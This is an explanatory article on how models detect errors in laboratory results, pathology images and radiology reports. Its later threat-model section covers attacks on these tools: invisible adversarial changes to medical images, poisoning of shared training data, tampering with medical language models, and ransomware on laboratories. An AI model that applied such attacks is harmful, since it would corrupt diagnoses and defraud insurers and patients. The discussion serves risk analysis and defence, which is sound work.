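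For nine of the ten tests, the new method let fewer affected results through than either an ordinary EWMA or a linear regression version, by the median across all biases. The exception was the red cell count, where 2,460 results went through before the new method detected the bias, compared with 2,298 for the ordinary EWMA. Lorde and colleagues also report that the linear version was slightly faster for some tests at particular sizes of bias.

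Testing at separate hospitals makes the result more convincing, but the drift was still artificial. A real fault may grow slowly, come and go, or affect only high values. An experiment that shifts all results by the same percentage doesn't show how quickly the method would find such a fault.

### Tumour markers

Tumour markers are hard to monitor with PBRTQC because a single patient can shift the average a long way. Most patients have low values, but a few with advanced cancer have very high ones. *A Comparative Study of the Clinical Laboratory Quality Control Performance of AI-PBRTQC* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for six of these markers at Peking University First Hospital.

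Their neural network predicted each result from age, sex, department, diagnosis and a baseline value, and an EWMA monitored the residuals. The team trained and tuned the methods on data from January to August 2025 and tested them on data from September to November. They took runs of 3,000 consecutive results and, at a random point in each, introduced an error of one or two times the allowable limit of 25%.

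The researchers aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or one per 1,000 results from a properly working analyser. At that rate, the neural network reduced the number of patients affected before detection by an average of 62% compared with ordinary PBRTQC. Another machine-learning method, which first grouped patients with similar results, did 23% worse than ordinary PBRTQC.

Results varied considerably around the average. When the team lowered all results for CA19-9, a marker used mainly in pancreatic cancer, by 25%, the neural network detected the change after about 91 patients and the ordinary method after 212. Each figure came from only ten test runs, so chance could explain the difference. About half of all the comparisons were statistically significant. When the team instead added a constant amount, equal to 25% of the median, to the CA19-9 results, neither method detected the change.

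False alarms were also hard to keep within the target for one marker, PROGRP. Both the neural network and ordinary PBRTQC raised them at a rate of 0.5%, five times the target, until Su and colleagues widened the limits by a quarter. They could do this because they knew which data contained no added errors. They acknowledge that a working laboratory would discover the problem only after investigating many false alarms.

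The team also ran the neural network and ordinary PBRTQC side by side on the hospital's results. A batch of tests for another marker, neuron-specific enolase, came out too high because staff had been slow to centrifuge the blood. The neural network raised an alarm a day before ordinary PBRTQC did. This is one of the few reports of such a model finding a real fault, though it is a single event and the fault was in sample handling, not the analyser.

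### Normal results in an abnormal combination

Patient-based real-time quality control (PBRTQC) tracks one test across many patients. Multivariate anomaly detection can find an error in a single sample because it checks many of one patient's test results together.

Suppose a chemistry panel, a set of tests on one blood sample, gives a sodium of 136, a chloride of 106 and a bicarbonate of 28 mmol/L. All three are within common reference intervals. But the anion gap, here sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate, is only 2 mmol/L, when a typical value is around 10. One of the three measurements may be wrong. Low albumin and some blood cancers can also reduce the gap, so the laboratory would need to check before rejecting the sample.

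Chemists know about this relationship and can write a rule for it. A model can also learn relationships for which nobody has written a rule. One simple way to measure how unusual a combination is, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how the tests normally vary together. For two tests, its square is

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the distances of the two results from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the tests. Take two tests with a correlation of 0.9, which means that they nearly always rise and fall together. If both results are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D² is about 2.4. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, D² is 45. With normally distributed results, only one pair in 1,000 would exceed 13.8. Separate reference intervals would pass all four results, since each interval extends about two standard deviations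 either way.

In a 2024 study, Farrell applied multivariate anomaly detection to routine chemistry results. He found that the relationships between tests could reveal unusual combinations even when no single result crossed its usual limit. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad think such models could help find contamination and sample mix-ups. Their summary of Farrell's study doesn't include how many alerts were correct, which a laboratory would need to know to estimate the extra work.

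The infusion-fluid model by Spies and colleagues found contamination that staff had missed. The researchers had panels from 312,721 hospital patients and calculated how ten common fluids would change 54,000 of the samples. They then mapped the samples so that those with similar results lay close together. The model's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.89.

That figure depends partly on how the team decided what was correct. If the model and the laboratory staff agreed about a sample, the team accepted their answer, and an expert reviewed only the disagreements. If both missed contamination, their answer would therefore count as correct.

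### Letting a model release results

Autoverification rules hold a result if it breaks any one of them. A model can instead use the whole report to estimate how likely it is to need review. The laboratory chooses a threshold, and the software releases every report that scores below it.

Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed such a model for a biochemistry laboratory, using 6,382 reports with 38 biochemical values and the patients' demographic details. They split the reports into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. The best model, a random forest, had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.985, compared with 0.742 for logistic regression, a simpler method.

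When the team then tested the system in operation, it passed 88.14% of reports with a false-negative rate of 0.62%, and the median turnaround time fell from 89 to 68 minutes. These results are stronger evidence than an AUROC alone because they include an effect on the laboratory's work. But rules can save a similar amount of time. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, a rule-based system passed 78.86% of samples, and turnaround fell from 126 to 101 minutes. The two laboratories ran different tests, so the figures don't show which approach is better. Median turnaround can also fall even if the reports that the software holds take longer than before.

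### What counts as a false negative

The 0.62% false-negative rate is hard to interpret because Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad don't define "false negative" in their account of Zhu's study. In autoverification, the term usually means a false release, a result that the software let through when a person should have reviewed it. But some researchers might treat "pass" as the positive outcome, so a false negative would be a sound result that the software held back.

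Even if the 0.62% refers to false releases, the number of patients affected depends on what it is a percentage of. Out of 10,000 reports, the system would release 8,814. If 0.62% of those were wrong, about 55 faulty reports would go out. If 1,000 reports needed review and the system missed 0.62% of them, only about six would go out.

Wang and colleagues described their categories more clearly in an earlier study of 52 biochemistry tests. Three laboratory practitioners agreed on which samples were invalid, meaning that the results were implausible or that someone needed to consider the patient's condition before releasing them. The first models, trained on far more valid samples than invalid ones, had AUROCs as high as 0.98 but false-negative rates of 44.1 to 68.2%.

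The researchers retrained the models with more data and artificial examples of invalid results. A combination of the best three models had a false-negative rate of 0.411%. On real results, the combination passed 87 to 94% of samples in each half-hour, while the laboratory's existing rules passed 50.2 to 65.1%. Holding fewer samples would mean less work for staff, but the benefit depends on whether the three practitioners judged the training samples correctly.

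Demirci and colleagues found that that judgement can greatly change how accurate a network appears. They compared a neural network with specialists reviewing 3,829 samples during routine work, and it seemed to find only 27.8% of invalid results. Specialists then rechecked, without time pressure, the samples on which the two disagreed. They decided the network had been right about 127 results that the first reviewers had accepted, and its sensitivity rose to 91%. Here too, nobody rechecked the samples on which the network and the first reviewers agreed.

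Laboratories can estimate how often software wrongly releases results by reviewing a random sample of those it passed. During a trial of the rules in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, two senior technologists checked 151 of 4,540 passed results and found none that had been wrongly released. This is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, or about 90 of the 4,540. Even if the software wrongly released 0.62% of results, reviewers checking 151 would find no errors about four times in ten.

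### False releases and false holds

Releasing a wrong result can lead a doctor to treat an illness the patient doesn't have, or to miss one they do. Holding a correct result delays it and adds to staff work. The delay may be harmless for a routine cholesterol test but dangerous if the result shows very high potassium in a patient whose heart rhythm is already unstable.

A laboratory can set the threshold by comparing these costs. If p is the probability that a result is faulty, holding it makes sense when

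p > cost of a false hold / (cost of a false hold + cost of a false release)

If releasing a faulty result is 50 times as bad as holding a sound one, the laboratory should hold any result with more than about a 2% chance of being faulty. If it is only nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%. The right threshold therefore varies between tests and patients, and the calculation works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities, because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks the results.

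An overall error rate treats false releases and false holds as equally serious. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend that researchers report the two separately, along with the number of results that staff must review and what happens to critical values. They also want separate figures for the results that specialists find difficult. These figures matter because a model can achieve a high pass rate by handling thousands of easy reports correctly.

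### What laboratories use now

Su and colleagues describe ordinary PBRTQC as widely used, but say that false alarms and slow detection have limited its use for tumour markers. Machine-learning versions are much less established. The team mentions their use in some specialised screening programmes, but in its own hospital only one marker had produced alerts from real results by the time of publication.

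Rule-based autoverification is also in everyday use. The thyroid system processed 57,488 specimens in its first three months of official operation and passed 75.2% of them. Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry and immunoassay*, studied a hospital in Türkiye whose commercial software applies rules for delta checks, critical values and analyser warnings.

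In 2024, Lorde and colleagues found that most machine-learning models for quality control and error detection had never run on live patient data. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad reviewed research up to August 2026 and still found few studies of routine use and limited evidence of lasting benefit. Continued use can also create a problem, because a model that learns from previously released results may learn from its own decisions.

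## How do models flag abnormal images and errors in written reports?

Blood analysers produce numbers, whereas biopsies and scans produce images, and doctors usually receive the findings from those images as written reports. Models that check images and reports have the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms as models that check blood results.

### From a glass slide to a score

Laboratory staff cut a biopsy into thin slices, stain them so that the cells stand out, and mount them on glass. A scanner then makes a digital image of the slide. This image is too large for most neural networks to process at once, so software cuts it into square tiles, often 224 or 256 pixels on each side. An image of 50,000 by 40,000 pixels gives about 40,000 tiles at the 224-pixel size.

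A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, then converts each tile into an embedding. This is a list of numbers that describes how the tissue looks, so tiles that look alike have similar embeddings. Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) describe one such model, Virchow, in *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*. They trained it on about 1.5 million slides from roughly 100,000 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

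This training required no labeled tiles. Two versions of the network, a "student" and a "teacher", received different crops of the same tile, and the student learned to match the teacher's output. To do this, it had to pick up tissue features that both crops shared.

A second model, the aggregator, combines the embeddings into one description of the slide. In a common design, this is a weighted average:

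z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here h₁ is the embedding of the first tile, a₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, 20 cancerous tiles among 40,000 would contribute only 0.05% of the result. The aggregator instead learns to give suspicious tiles more weight, and converts z into a score for the whole slide. It can learn this from the diagnosis of each specimen, so pathologists don't have to outline the tumours.

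Small tumours are still easy to miss. When a pathologist reviewed the errors of a cancer detector built on Virchow, specimens with only small areas of tumour made up 45.2% of the missed cancers.

### An authorised tool for prostate cancer

The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised Paige Prostate, a commercial tool that detects cancer in prostate tissue. Vorontsov and colleagues compared it with their Virchow-based detector, which covers many types of cancer, on stored slides from the Paige Prostate test set. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.995 for Paige Prostate and 0.980 for the general detector. Paige Prostate was trained on 66,713 tissue blocks, while the general detector's training data included only 2,829 prostate samples.

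Many of the researchers worked for Paige, the company that makes the product. The comparison measured how well each model separated cancer from healthy tissue on stored slides. It did not test whether pathologists who use the tool find more cancers or make fewer mistakes.

A detector with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. Across 16 types of cancer, the general detector had an AUC of 0.950. At a threshold that found 95% of cancers, its specificity was 72.5%, so it would flag 275 of every 1,000 cancer-free specimens. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers still need to establish the clinical value of such models, including through prospective studies in working laboratories.

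### Blood cells, protein bands and tubes

For a blood smear, staff spread a drop of blood on a slide and identify the cells under a microscope. General-purpose language models that accept images have done poorly at identifying these cells. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Pathology* describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 identified 88% of normal blood cells but only 54% of abnormal ones, which matter most for finding disease.

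Electrophoresis uses an electric field to separate the proteins in a blood sample. A narrow spike or band can mean that one group of cells is making large amounts of a single antibody, as happens in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Elfert and colleagues used results from 69,722 people to develop models that detect this pattern. On 1,000 test samples, the sensitivity was 89.9% and the specificity 99.8%, so the model missed about one in ten abnormal samples and wrongly flagged about one in 500 normal ones.

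*Machine Learning for the Interpretation of Serum Protein and Immunofixation Electrophoresis*, another review, reports even better results from some studies. Thiemann and colleagues had no false positives and one false negative on a large set of "confident cases". That phrase suggests the set left out doubtful samples, which are the ones a laboratory would most want help with.

Other models check the quality of the sample itself. Chen and colleagues, whose work Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad review, developed a model that recognises haemolysis, jaundiced serum and fatty serum. It was 97%, 93% and 97% accurate respectively on a separate set of 21,000 samples. This could help laboratories that still judge haemolysis by eye.

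### Changing the order of work

Some radiology tools check scans for signs of an emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, and move flagged scans up the reading list, though the radiologist still reads every scan. El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, call this worklist prioritisation.

Suppose 30 head scans are waiting and a radiologist reads one every six minutes. The scan in 25th place would wait 144 minutes. If the tool detects bleeding and moves this scan to the front, the radiologist reads it next.

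Now suppose the tool misses a bleed on the tenth scan, which would have waited 54 minutes. If the tool moves five later scans to the front, the scan with the missed bleed waits 84 minutes. Each false alarm also pushes other patients back.

If the hospital instead let the tool clear scans that looked normal, nobody would read the tenth scan. The error that delayed the diagnosis by half an hour would now prevent it, and the patient might go home with a bleed. A hospital that uses a tool only to reorder the list therefore needs to measure waiting times, including those of patients whose disease the tool misses. A hospital that lets a tool clear scans needs to know how many cleared scans show disease.

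Published accuracy figures for image models may also be too high. El Rai and colleagues warn that neighbouring slices from one patient's scan can end up in both the training and test data. The model is then tested on images very similar to those it was trained on.

### How language models check a report

A radiology report usually has a findings section, which describes the images, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. Researchers have tested language models on several kinds of error:

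- **Wrong side:** a fracture of the right tibia becomes a fracture of the left.
- **Missing negation:** "no evidence of bleeding" loses its first word.
- **Contradiction:** the findings describe a clear fracture line, but the impression rules out a fracture.
- **Mismatched details:** a report on a male patient describes a uterus.

Typically, the model receives the report and a list of errors to look for, and it returns each suspected error with a reason. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) also trained models for this task. Their data included 1,656 chest reports that GPT-4 wrote at their request, half of them with errors. According to RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, accuracy depended heavily on which model the researchers started from.

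A checker can sometimes find a contradiction from the text alone. But if a radiologist writes "left" throughout a report on a right knee, the report is consistent, and the checker needs other information, such as the doctor's order or the image, to find the error.

Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*, compared X-ray reports with orders at a hospital group in Taiwan to find left-right errors. They used GPT-4o to extract each body part and its side from the text and convert them to standard terms. A rule-based program then checked whether the body part on that side could appear in the X-ray the doctor had ordered. A right collarbone fracture can appear on a chest X-ray, which shows both collarbones, but not on an X-ray of the left shoulder.

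Yale's pathology department has begun a trial of a similar check. *Yale develops AI to curb pathology errors*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a tool that compares pathology reports with surgeons' notes and request forms, and alerts the pathologist if the side or site differs. The article gives no performance figures.

Comparing a report with the image can also help detect errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a study of 898 reports that a commercial tool had flagged for possible wrong-side errors. About 64% of the flags were false. A newer system based on generative AI classified 97.4% of these reports correctly from the text alone and 98.3% when it also used the images. Because every report had already been flagged, the study doesn't show how many wrong-side errors the new system would find by itself.

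### Errors that models miss

Two general-purpose models performed poorly in one test of detecting errors inserted into radiology reports. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, made four versions of each of 256 reports, each version with a different kind of error. GPT-4.1 detected an error in 66.5% of the 1,024 altered reports and Llama 3.3 in 54.0%.

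Both models were best at detecting unsuitable recommendations, such as an urgent scan after a normal result, and worst at detecting physically impossible findings. One altered report described "metal calcifications" in the brain, which any radiologist would recognise as impossible. GPT-4.1 detected 46.2% of impossible findings in CT reports and 33.7% in MRI reports.

The prompt was simple and included no examples, so better instructions might improve these results. Some of the inserted errors may also have been undetectable. One example moved a lesion from the right frontal lobe to the left, which a model couldn't detect from the text unless the report mentioned the side elsewhere. Every report in the test contained an error, so the detection rates don't show how often the models would wrongly flag a correct report.

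Results were better in a study of errors that radiologists had made in their daily work. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on reports that someone at their hospital had later corrected. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, found 89% of 1,431 errors. On a set of 100 reports with errors and 100 without, it found 83%, compared with 80% for junior radiologists and 78% for senior ones. It wrongly flagged 3% of the error-free reports, while the radiologists flagged 0 to 1%.

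This comparison may favour the model. The researchers used language models, including DeepSeek-R1, to suggest errors for the answer key, although a senior radiologist made the final decisions. They also left out reports whose errors could be confirmed only by rechecking the images.

### False alerts on ordinary reports

Real errors in reports are rare, as swapped blood samples are, so false alerts are a problem for models that check reports. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on head CT reports in *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*. On reports with known errors, it detected 84% of interpretation errors and 89% of factual errors, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. The team then ran it on 10,000 unaltered reports that physicians had considered free of errors. GPT-4 found 96 errors, but only about 5% of its alerts were correct.

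Songsoo Kim, the first author, later led a study of how to reduce the false alerts. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divided the checking into three steps. A small model first kept only the findings and impression. A larger model, OpenAI's o3, then listed possible errors. In the third step, o3 reviewed its list and discarded items that radiologists would normally accept.

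On 1,000 unaltered reports, the three steps produced 88 alerts, 14 of them correct, while a single prompt produced 192, 12 of them correct. Using three steps also reduced the estimated cost from $586 to $270 per 1,000 reports, mainly because people had fewer alerts to review. But reviewers looked only at flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors both methods missed.

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported far fewer false alerts. Two senior radiologists labelled 95,582 real reports from a hospital in Kunming, China, without seeing any model's output. They found errors in 4.6%. Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, detected 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its alerts were correct.

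The false-alert rates below come from each study's published figures:

| Study | Model and method | Reports | False alerts per 1,000 reports | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, head CT | GPT-4 | 10,000 | about 180 | about 5% |
| Kim and colleagues, several scan types | o3, single prompt | 1,000 | 180 | 6% |
| Kim and colleagues, several scan types | o3, three steps | 1,000 | 74 | 16% |
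| Wang and colleagues, several scan types | Qwen3 | 95,582 | about 5 | 90% |

Errors were more common in the Kunming reports, but this explains only part of the difference. Even if 4.6% of the reports in the three-step study had contained errors and the method had found all of them, its PPV would have been only about 39%. The models, languages and report formats also differed, and no study has separated their effects.

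A checker's measured performance also depends on what counts as an error. Wang and colleagues counted spelling mistakes and misnumbered conclusions as errors. In *RadCLARE*, a study of another Chinese error checker, experts found 506 errors in 1,000 reports. The checker detected 437 of them, with a precision (another name for PPV) of 88.3%. A tool that mostly finds typing mistakes could have a high PPV, so a hospital needs separate figures for errors that could harm patients.

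Qwen3's results are unusually good. On a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV, it scored 0.94 against the radiologists' final labels. The two radiologists' first opinions scored only 0.79 against each other, before they discussed their disagreements and settled on the final labels. Qwen3 also did well on 44,839 reports from a second hospital, but that hospital belonged to the same university and the same two radiologists labelled its reports. Independent teams would need to repeat the study before other hospitals could expect similar results.

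Wang and colleagues gave the model only the report text, so it could detect when an impression left out a tumour mentioned in the findings, but not when the radiologist had overlooked a tumour on the scan.

### Language models and contaminated samples

Models that are good with language aren't necessarily good with laboratory numbers. As noted earlier, GPT-4 did worse than trained staff at recognising simulated infusion-fluid contamination. Researchers have since tested many newer models on radiology reports, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Zhou and colleagues) and GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Wang and colleagues). There seems to be no published test of these newer models on fluid contamination, and success with radiology reports doesn't show that a model can recognise it.

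### When equipment or writing style changes

Images of the same tissue can look different when they come from different laboratories. One laboratory may stain the tissue more darkly or cut thicker slices, and scanners differ in colour and sharpness. A pathologist learns to ignore these differences, but a model calculates its score from the pixels, so these differences may change the score. If most of the cancer slides in its training data came from one scanner, the model could learn to associate that scanner's colours with cancer.

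Zhang and colleagues say that older pathology models may be sensitive to differences in staining, tissue processing and scanning when used outside the setting where they were developed. Foundation models may cope better because they learn from more varied images. The developers of one such model, RudolfV, used slides from more than 15 laboratories with 129 types of staining.

There is some evidence that this approach works. About half of the specimens used to test the Virchow-based cancer detector came from institutions outside Memorial Sloan Kettering, and its AUC was similar on those and on the centre's own specimens. But the test didn't isolate the effect of changing a scanner or a stain. Zhang and colleagues still list performance at new institutions as an unsolved problem. They also warn that some test data may overlap with the data used to train foundation models, which would make performance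 on new slides look better than it is.

Report checkers can fail when the format changes. During development, Kim and colleagues found that their language model often mistook page breaks and administrative details for part of the report, causing false alerts. Removing them helped with hospital reports but made little difference on an already cleaned public collection. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3 made more mistakes on spine reports, which they attribute partly to the many terms radiologists use for similar bone changes.

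Weng and colleagues compared performance on artificial and real reports. GPT-4o, without the rule-based program, had a PPV of 98% on a balanced set in which they had created errors by swapping "left" and "right". On real reports from a hospital branch that had supplied none of the training data, its PPV fell to 22%. The PPV of ClinicalBERT, a smaller model trained on medical text, fell from 98% to 5%.

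Much of this drop occurred because real errors were rare, appearing in 1.2% of the group's real reports overall. At that rate, GPT-4o's sensitivity and specificity on the artificial set would give a PPV of about 36%. The further fall to 22% suggests the real reports were also harder to check.

One reason may be that radiologists at these hospitals often describe several X-rays in one report, sometimes without headings. A correct report may therefore mention the left shoulder in one sentence and the right knee in the next. False alerts were more common when a report covered more orders. Adding the rule-based program raised the PPV at the new branch from 22% to 70% without reducing the share of errors found. Those rules depend on local X-ray practice and wording, so another hospital would probably have to adapt them.

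## Who might want to mislead these tools, and what access would they need?

A new scanner or an unfamiliar report format can mislead a model by accident. A person could also mislead one on purpose by altering its inputs, its training data or the software that runs it. Security researchers prepare for this with a threat model, which states who the attacker is and what they want, know and can change.

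### Aims, knowledge and access

Some attackers would want the tool to miss an anomaly, so that a false result passes as normal. Others would want it to raise many false alerts. In the earlier laboratory example, a model with 99.9% specificity finds 45 swaps and raises about 100 false alerts. If someone caused another 900 false alerts, the PPV would fall from 31% to about 4%. The model would still find the same 45 swaps, but staff might stop investigating its alerts. If the software also holds suspicious results for review, the extra false alerts would delay sound results.

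Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can calculate which changes will alter its output. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the model and may practise on a similar one. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) fooled their own image classifiers in both ways. Someone who swaps a whole sample doesn't need a model and only has to know what a normal sample looks like.

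The table lists possible attackers and where each could interfere. It follows from how the tools receive their data and doesn't record actual cases.

| Attacker | Aim | Point of entry | Outcome wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Hide drug use | Specimen | Missed anomaly |
| Provider | Get paid for unnecessary treatment | Image, report or billing record | False anomalies in chosen patients |
| Insider | Hide a mistake or harm a patient | Specimen, stored result or report | Missed anomaly |
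| Extortionist | Force a hospital to pay | Hospital's or supplier's network | Disruption, possibly through false alerts |
| Supplier | Make a product look reliable | Instrument, training data or software update | Missed anomaly, such as hidden drift |
| State | Disrupt care or damage trust in it | Any of these, or messages between analyser and laboratory software | Either |

A patient has access for a few minutes and needs no computer skills. An insider has a valid login and may know when the checks run. A nurse who realised too late that she had mislabelled a tube, for example, might be able to change the record before anyone compared the samples.

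A supplier can reach much further, since one update may go to every hospital that uses the product. An outsider who breaks into the supplier's systems gains the same reach. Attackers can also work through training data. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, and *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* notes that a malicious participant can corrupt what the model learns. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* names drug companies among those who might tamper with medical language models for their own benefit.

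### The argument from payment

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that the amount of money in medicine makes it a likely target. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and they cite an estimate that fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011.

Insurers pay according to codes that describe each diagnosis and treatment. Some providers "upcode", choosing whichever codes bring the highest payment. Insurers spend millions searching for unjustified codes and often demand a particular test result as proof. Finlayson and colleagues expected them to start demanding a model's confirmation as well. Anyone who secretly influenced the model could then redirect large sums.

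One of their examples starts from the real case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To prevent such fraud, an insurer might require a model to confirm from a photograph that a patient needs surgery. A dishonest doctor could then make changes to the photographs that are too small to see. If the cases were borderline, a human reviewer would struggle to prove that anything was wrong, because honest experts also disagree about such cases.

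Insurers could also cheat. If an insurer had to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic eye disease, it could save money by altering mildly abnormal images so that the model classified them as healthy. A company testing a cancer drug might alter scans to make its results look better. These examples were hypothetical when the paper appeared.

The paper also gives technical reasons why medicine may be vulnerable. Hospitals take images in standard positions, so an attack doesn't have to work under changing conditions, as one against a self-driving car would. Many medical models start from the same few published networks, which makes it easier for an attacker to practise on a copy. Foundation models could increase this risk, since many tools may share one base. Hospitals also replace software slowly. In 2013, most still used a diagnostic coding system published in 1978.

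In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues brought the argument to doctors and policymakers and emphasized insurance claims more than images. Finlayson explained in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) that insurers already used machine learning to make first decisions on claims. He considers it a simple form of attack when providers try different codes to see which the insurer will pay for.

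This argument applies to some hospital tools much more than others. Finlayson suggests asking whether the people who supply the data and the organisation that runs the model want different things. A laboratory that checks its own samples for mix-ups wants the model to be right, and nobody's payment depends on its output. A conflict could arise if the hospital sent the same data to an insurer whose model decided whether to pay.

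### Simpler ways to cheat

A person who can alter an image before a model analyses it can often do something easier, such as change the finished report, enter a false billing code or send another patient's image. The review *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* describes a nurse who gave a patient a tetanus booster but coded it as an office visit for back pain, which the patient denied having.

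The 2018 paper answers part of this objection. X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or search for copies that a provider had already submitted. Another patient's image might fail this check, but a slightly altered image of the right patient would pass. Finlayson adds that doctors who would refuse to send a fake image might be comfortable choosing the most favourable of several real ones.

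Neither answer fully deals with a false report. The attacker has no reason to alter the image if the insurer relies only on the report. But if someone compares the report with the image, a false report may stand out, and the attacker might have to alter both.

Finlayson accepted much of the criticism. In 2019 he could find no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals, so he didn't think attacks on those models were realistic yet. He also thought people were unlikely to use such attacks to injure patients. He pointed out that pacemaker hacks had existed for more than a decade and few people seemed motivated to carry them out.

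Some people who alter a model's input may have good reasons. *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (Slee, 2019) describes workarounds, where a professional changes an input to correct a machine's mistake. A doctor might reword a claim because the insurer's software keeps rejecting a treatment the patient needs, or to get paid for a treatment the patient doesn't need. The two claims can look the same if nobody knows the correct decision for that patient.

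One defence that Finlayson's group proposed in 2019 was to store a hash, a short code calculated from the data at the moment of capture, so that investigators could later check whether anyone had changed the file. Slee objects that such controls would also stop honest workarounds. He thinks the 2019 paper pays too little attention to insurers' own incentives, although the 2018 paper did include an insurer among its attackers. Laboratories could face a similar problem if staff learned to re-enter sound results that the software kept holding.

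Whether fraudsters would bother with a model depends on what each method costs them. If two methods bring the same payment, the cheaper one has the lower total of

cost of the method + (chance of detection × penalty)

Suppose the penalty is $100,000. A false code costs nothing to enter but has a 5% chance of detection, so its expected cost is $5,000. An altered image costs $2,000 to prepare and has a 1% chance of detection, so its expected cost is $3,000, which makes it the better choice for a fraudster. If insurers caught only 2% of false codes, the expected cost of a false code would drop to $2,000, and the fraudster would have no reason to attack the model.

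These numbers are invented, but real ones could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would need to know how often insurers pay on the basis of a model's output and how often insurers catch ordinary fraud. Audits could also compare submitted images with the originals to see whether anyone alters images before submitting them.

### Whether anyone has deceived a clinical model

The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre where two members of Finlayson's group worked, wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". Ridley (2019), in *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?*, also reported that the most advanced attacks had not yet appeared in health care AI, but that manipulation of billing codes was extremely common.

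Both statements predate most of the tools described above, so they don't show whether anyone has deceived a clinical model since. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that none had occurred, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary model error. A hospital that hasn't kept the original data may be unable to tell which it was.

### The Synnovis attack

Attacks on the computer systems that laboratories depend on are much better documented. On 3 June 2024, the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and GP surgeries in south-east London. The group stole patient data and used ransomware, which locks an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand payment.

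By late September, the two most affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 acute outpatient appointments and 1,710 elective procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). NHS England had not validated the management data behind these numbers.

Counts of patient harm from the attack vary. In November 2024, the NHS board for the area linked 498 safety incidents to the attack and classed 114 as low harm and five as moderate (Digital Health News, *Synnovis attack led to at least five cases of ‘moderate’ patient harm*, 2024). NHS data that Bloomberg later obtained showed two cases of severe harm and 11 of moderate harm (Digital Health News, *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm*, 2025). The Health Service Journal then counted nearly 600 incidents. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, with one case of severe harm and 14 of moderate harm.

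Hospitals don't all record harm in the same way. The board had said that all five of its cases of moderate harm were at Guy's and St Thomas' trust. But the trust later said it had recorded no harm, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack continues to disrupt healthcare in London nearly two years later* (2026).

One patient died unexpectedly at King's College Hospital trust during the attack. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) quotes the trust's finding that "a long wait for a blood test result" was one of several contributing factors. The trust said it could not determine whether the attack had directly affected the outcome.

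South London and Maudsley trust was still using paper requests and uploading results by hand more than 18 months after the attack. As of January 2026, it estimated that 161,560 pathology reports had gone into patient records late, and it had logged 122 safety incidents involving incorrect, missing or delayed results. The trust warned that manual work could lead to transcription errors and patient mix-ups. Anomaly tools look for errors like these, but a delta check can't work if the earlier result isn't in the system.

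The attackers' motive is uncertain. Qilin told the BBC that it had acted in revenge for the UK government's part in a war it did not name. If that were true, the attack would have been partly political, although it used extortion methods.

### Cold rooms in France

An attack in November 2026 came closer to tampering with samples. EFS (2026), the French national blood service, reported that a cyber incident at a refrigeration supplier had affected cold rooms holding plasma and stored samples at three sites. The incident raised the rooms' temperature and defrosting thresholds to very high levels.

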